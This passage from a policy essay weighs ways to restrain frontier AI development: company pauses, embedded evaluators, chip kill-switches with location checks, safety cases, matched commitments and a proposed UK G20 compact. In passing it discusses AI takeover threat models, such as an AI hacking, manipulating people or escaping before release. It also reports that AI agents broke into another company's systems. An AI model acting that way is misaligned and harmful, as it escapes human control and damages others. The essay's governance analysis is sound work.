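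Amodei's promise to stop is hard to rely on, because he doesn't have to accept anybody else's judgement about when it applies. After raising $81 billion, Anthropic also has shareholders who would lose a great deal if he did stop.

### Promised, done and checked

By early December 2026, the year's acts of restraint had reached very different stages.

| Step | Status | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
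| OpenAI's August training pause | Done, and partly lifted within weeks | Very little |
| Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra | Done | That the model never came out, but not the tests behind the decision |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Begun | Whatever the evaluators are free to publish |
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | Under way until January | Little, unless the evaluators report on it |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Promised, as an experiment | Little, unless the evaluators report on it |
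| The Accord's four layers of control | Promised by six companies | Depends on what the companies and auditors publish |
| Hotline with China | The White House has taken first steps | Whether it exists, but perhaps not how it is used |

Outsiders know more about the failures than about the restraint. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published its own investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August. Nobody has published anything comparable on whether a training pause happened as described, or on what the company did with the time. This weakens the strategy of leading by example, because a rival that can't see that Anthropic has slowed down has less reason to follow.

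Embedded evaluators are meant to fill this gap, and Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He thinks evaluators without such backing would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned large fees from Enron and failed to expose its fraud.

Pay is one of Karpf's main worries. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expects that an evaluator doing similar work at the next desk for $80,000 will eventually apply for one. But if evaluators earn as much as employees, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company. Karpf also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff to be a real check on Anthropic and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there.

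These objections to voluntary evaluation are serious, but Amodei can accept most of them because his November principles would make evaluators compulsory. A levy on the companies could pay the evaluators' salaries, and a rule against moving straight into a job at a company they had examined would address part of the conflict of interest.

### Who sets the pace, and who profits?

Karpf's deeper objection is that Amodei shouldn't be the one to decide. He believes Amodei is sincere but thinks every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic, which was already winning, and that Amodei would revise any part that got in the company's way. A rule requiring everyone to adopt Anthropic's existing practices would burden Anthropic the least. Karpf notes that Amodei's fears had not led him to postpone the sale of shares. Karpf would rather have existing agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, hold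 companies responsible for the harm their products do.

The suspicion is reasonable, but a policy can benefit Anthropic and still be a good one. A more useful question is which proposals would set Anthropic back relative to its rivals. The six-week delay would, and so would the 14-day wait, at least until a law applies it to everyone. Lifland's estimates suggest that both setbacks are small, and Anthropic chose both measures itself.

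Congress may soon make some of these decisions for the companies. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and Stanton reports that their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill, though the White House may resist it.

Until then, employees are among the few people who can both see what the companies are doing and make it harder for them to do it. Amodei's account of recruitment implies that companies listen to the people they want to hire, and they presumably listen at least as carefully to the employees they need to keep. Some employees take the job even though they think the work is extremely dangerous. When Carlsmith joined Anthropic in 2025, he wrote that the technology such companies were building had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future.

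An employee in this position resembles Williams's chemist, George, but has more options. They can work only on safety, sign a letter, warn the public or resign. The risk is that thousands of worried employees each stay to be a good influence while the company continues at nearly the same speed. Employees who have decided in advance what would make them leave are less likely to stay on in this way. Similarly, a company that says it would stop is more likely to do so if it has already decided under what conditions.

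## Which policies work when enforcement is partial?

A global ban on superintelligence can fail if one country cheats. Milder policies can do some good even if several countries ignore them, and some require no cooperation from anyone else. But milder policies also do less to stop anyone from building a dangerous system.

### Protective technology

In 2002 Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. People may eventually invent both kinds, but governments and funders can influence which comes first. Nielsen gives the example of missile defence, which would make a much bigger difference if it worked before many countries had long-range missiles than afterwards.

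In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), who cofounded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues for speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack and don't give more power to a central authority. Because an AI might try to take over the world by hacking computers, creating a plague or manipulating people, he wants more secure software, cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines and better ways to check claims online. He would also consider making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hijacks it and causes a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure it.

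Most defensive measures need no enforcement, because one country's air filters still work when another country refuses to take part. They are also politically easy to adopt. Britain's 2026 budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and protecting public services, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Anthropic (2026) included similar measures in its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals for governments, and warned that stockpiles and hardened infrastructure take years to build.

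The main problem with relying on defences is time. Buterin found one criticism of his original essay especially compelling, that defences might take decades while superintelligence might take only a few years, so people also have to slow down the dangerous technology. Some dangers may also have no defence. Nielsen calls these "dominant recipes for ruin" and thinks the only protection may be not to develop the technologies that lead to them. A superintelligence could well find an attack that nobody had prepared for.

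### Sharing safety research

A developer can give its safety research to rivals without asking for anything in return, because it benefits if the research makes them safer. In the 1960s American officials publicly described the electronic locks on their nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar.

Unlike a lock on a bomb, alignment research can make the technology it is meant to control more useful. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements about which of its answers are better. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used an early version to train systems to play Atari games and control simulated robots, partly as a step towards alignment. Researchers later applied it to language models, and in 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model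 trained this way to those of an ordinary GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. The method helped make ChatGPT a success, which brought a lot of money into the race. Christiano has argued that the research sped up progress only modestly, since others would soon have done something similar.

Safety research can therefore speed up capabilities, but it may still be worth doing. In the worked example about delay, the chance of catastrophe starts at 20 percent and an extra year lowers it by 4 percentage points, so three months lower it by about one point. A discovery that directly lowers the risk by one point is worthwhile if it brings dangerous AI forward by less than three months. Nobody can measure either effect well, but work on detecting deception or securing model weights probably advances capabilities less than work on making models follow instructions. Companies also have a commercial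 reason to fund work on following instructions, so public money would do more good elsewhere.

Carlsmith warns that shared safety work can also reveal trade secrets about how a company builds its models. He thinks this is easier to manage than the leaks that could come from submitting new systems to an international regulator. For example, a company could share a method for detecting deception without explaining how it trained the model it tested.

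### Building the brakes

Carlsmith calls preparing the means to stop AI development, without yet stopping it, "building the brakes." This preparation should appeal to people who disagree about the danger, because even someone who doubts that a stop will ever be necessary loses little by having the option.

Buterin describes a way to slow AI development, though he would build it only if he were convinced that legal liability was not enough. Every industrial AI chip would contain a secure component that shut it down unless it received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so no government could keep its own chips running while switching off everyone else's. Consumer devices would be exempt. He wants to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at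 a critical time, and thinks a year of urgent work could achieve as much as a century of complacent work.

A 90 percent cut in a developer's compute would probably set it back for long enough. Even if the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold a year, the developer would need a year to get back to where it was.

The bigger difficulty is that governments would have to start early, because existing chips don't have the component. If the world's total compute doubled every year and every new chip included the component, the old chips would take 3.3 years to fall to 10 percent of the total and 6.6 years to fall to 1 percent. Chinese chipmakers would have to take part too, or China's chips would keep running when everyone else's stopped. The design also lets any one of the three bodies switch off most of the world's AI by withholding its signature, so each would be an obvious target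 for hacking and blackmail.

Simpler features would be useful sooner. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) explains how a chip could prove its location by answering a coded message. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose answer arrives within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the sender. A smuggler can't make a distant chip seem closer, because the answer can be delayed but not sped up.

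Governments need to prepare diplomatically as well as technically. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) recommends writing treaty frameworks in advance, with agreed red lines, so that governments can adopt them quickly in a crisis. Western and Chinese AI scientists have already done some of the groundwork by discussing red lines at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, according to Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024). Each government should also settle in advance the conditions under which it would stop, because during a crisis it can always decide that things aren't quite bad enough to justify stopping.

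### Safety cases in domestic law

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An aircraft manufacturer has to satisfy the regulator that an airliner is safe before it can carry passengers, and the regulator doesn't have to prove that it is dangerous. A similar law for AI could apply before training, before release or both.

The American proposals of 2026 differ mainly in who can block an AI system. Under OpenAI's plan, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out, an outside evaluator could not block a release. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed that the government be able to block or deter one. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft but warned that they might come to resemble nuclear materials and need stricter rules. By November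 he wanted the government to be able to block training and internal use too. Those powers matter for loss of control because a dangerous system could escape before its developer applied to release it.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, would have licensed private organisations assess the largest developers. An organisation could lose its licence if it approved models that turned out to be unacceptably risky. This gives it a reason to be strict, but three details of the bill are worrying:

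- A model is acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In Bostrom's simplest calculation, the benefits of superintelligence outweigh even a 96 percent chance of killing everyone.
- Officials may raise the amount of compute at which the rules begin to apply, but the bill gives them no matching power to lower it. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, developers could match a model at today's threshold with an eighth of the compute in two years.
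- The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity by the federal government. Buterin thinks that militaries are the likeliest to cause a superintelligence disaster, and that safety laws exempt them by default.

A government can enforce a domestic law on its own, with inspectors, fines and whistleblower protections. Such a law can also cover foreign companies that want to sell to American customers, but not a foreign state that trains a model for its own use. Passing a strict law is harder than enforcing one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that, as of June 2026, the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that resembled what companies already did had become law.

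A strict law might also amount to a moratorium. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, said in November that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If that is right, no developer could honestly make a safety case for superintelligence today, and a conscientious regulator would have to refuse every application.

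### Commitments that rivals have to match

Under a conditional commitment, a developer or country promises to hold back as long as its rivals do the same. If AI is a stag hunt, each side has good reason to keep this promise. Carlsmith argues that the more credibly each rival shows it is willing to do its part, the more likely they all are to cooperate.

Voluntary restraint on nuclear testing has both failed and succeeded. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 with a long series of tests, and the United States followed within weeks. In June 1963 President Kennedy promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states didn't, and within two months the three countries signed a treaty banning such tests. It helped that atmospheric tests are easy to detect from abroad,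 whereas AI training runs are much harder to detect.

Monitoring doesn't have to be perfect, because if one side cheats, the other is free to resume. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, both countries stop capabilities research, and China secretly resumes at its old speed. If American inspectors notice after three months, the United States still has a three-month lead and can resume its own research. If the United States cheats for three months at the same speed, China ends up nine months behind instead of six. The leader can therefore move first at less risk, and China would probably want stronger monitoring before it agreed.

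The promise should also specify a proportionate response to cheating. If any violation releases everyone completely, the least careful developer determines how fast everyone moves, as with the exceptions in AI companies' safety policies. A better rule would let the others speed up only enough to cancel out the cheater's gain. Companies in the same country could ask their government to enforce a matching limit on all of them, which would also avoid the problem that competition law may forbid them to agree on one themselves.

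### Aguirre's line

Aguirre, who cofounded the Future of Life Institute, would let AI development continue but forbid systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable all at once, which he argues pose the greatest danger. He would still allow self-driving cars, which are autonomous but narrow, and expert systems that only answer questions, which can be general and capable but don't act on their own. He thinks such tools could provide most of what people want from AI. One such tool, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth as much compute to train as GPT-4.

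Since nobody can define the three properties precisely, he combines several measures:

- Governments limit training to 10²⁷ operations and limit how fast a system can run to 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100s.
- Developers of systems with all three properties are liable for any harm, even if they were not careless, and executives can be personally liable. A developer can avoid this by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or demonstrably safe.
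- Regulators license the most capable systems only if the developer can guarantee in advance, with numbers, that people will be able to control them.

The liability rules could work with little international enforcement, because anyone harmed could sue. But a company can't pay out more than it is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little more reason to prevent a disaster that kills millions than one that only bankrupts it. Aguirre accepts that regulation will ultimately be necessary. For the limits on compute, he thinks the United States and China must each decide for their own reasons not to build superintelligence, and then agree on a way to check each other.

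Aguirre's training limit is a thousand times higher than the one in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, so it would interfere much less with ordinary business but leave much less margin for error. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, governments would have to lower the limit tenfold every 2.2 years to hold capabilities steady. He lists this among the drawbacks, along with privacy objections and faster chips, which would bring ever smaller clusters under the rules.

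One easy way to cheat would be to make a capable model autonomous. Aguirre admits that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily convert in this way. Someone with access to a powerful question-answering model can write a program that prompts it for the next step and then carries that step out. An inspector who checked only the model's training compute would miss this.

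The proposal has also become harder to adopt since March 2025. Aguirre wrote then that autonomy lagged behind the other two properties and that no company had trained a model with 10²⁷ operations. Companies now sell agents that work for hours without supervision, and agents from OpenAI have broken into another company's systems. Adopting his proposal now would probably mean withdrawing products that people already use. Carlsmith likes the idea of steering AI towards safer designs, but he expects that relying on tools would mean giving up more than Aguirre hopes, and he doubts that people would accept that loss permanently.

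### The Manchester Compact

Britain is trying to get agreement on principles before anyone has a way to enforce them. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
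3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The announcement does not mention inspections or penalties, so a country that signed and then ignored the compact would face little more than criticism.

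The second and third guardrails are practical and resemble what the White House Accord already asks of American companies. The first is far more demanding. Read strictly, it would rule out superintelligence until somebody solves alignment, which the Institute's own warning suggests nobody has done. But it could also be read loosely enough for every company to say that it already complies. Countries that disagree about the danger may sign because they can read the guardrail differently, and the standards will have to specify what it means.

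Agreeing on principles first could still help. Inspectors can't check a limit until governments have defined it, and a common system for reporting incidents would give governments some practice at exchanging sensitive information. But Krasodomski stresses in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) that Britain needs the United States and China on board. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain has decided to seek this agreement before introducing its own AI law. That order seems wrong, since Britain could enforce a domestic law by itself, and the law might persuade other countries that the proposed standards are workable.

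### Too little or too much?

Supporters of a ban object that none of these policies prevents superintelligence. If four measures each cut the remaining risk by a tenth, a 20 percent chance of catastrophe would fall to about 13 percent, a big improvement but still an appalling risk. If superintelligence is almost certain to kill everyone, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, small reductions are worth even less. They doubt that people are clever enough to solve alignment, and would use the time gained by a ban to enhance human intelligence first. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade, which is longer than he trusts any limit to hold. He also thinks it would be a mistake to abandon technical safety work and rely entirely on a ban.

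Partial measures could make a ban easier or harder to achieve. Chip registers, location checks and trained inspectors would all help enforce one. But a government that has passed a mild law may feel it has dealt with the problem, and companies will say it has. Supporters of a ban therefore have good reason to favour measures that build the capacity to enforce one over those that only add paperwork.

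Better defences and location checks hardly reduce the leader's lead, although advocates of speed object that every measure does. Rules that make developers wait do reduce it, but the loss may be tolerable. Suppose that a law halted an American developer's capabilities research for 60 days three times a year, or about half the time. If Parrack is right that the developer's compute lets it work 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese rival, it would lose only about half a month of its lead each year. But if the two work at the same speed, it would lose its whole six-month lead in a year. A government could start with shorter waits and measure their effect on the lead before lengthening them.

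The table lists the policies roughly in order of how much enforcement they need.

| Policy | Enforcement needed | What happens if one party cheats or stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Protective technology | Almost none | Everyone else keeps their defences |
| Sharing safety research | None | The rival becomes safer, and perhaps more capable, without giving anything back |
| Manchester Compact | None so far | Other governments can criticise it |
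| Strict liability | Courts, and companies able to pay | Developers beyond the courts' reach escape |
| Safety cases | A national regulator that can refuse permission | Domestic cheats face penalties, while foreign rivals gain time |
| Matched commitments | Monitoring that detects cheating before the lead is gone | The others resume, having lost the time it took them to notice |
| Building the brakes | Cooperation from every major chipmaking country, and random inspections | Some chips keep running during a stop |
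| Aguirre's line | International limits on compute, and checks on how people use models | The cheat may build the system everyone else gave up |
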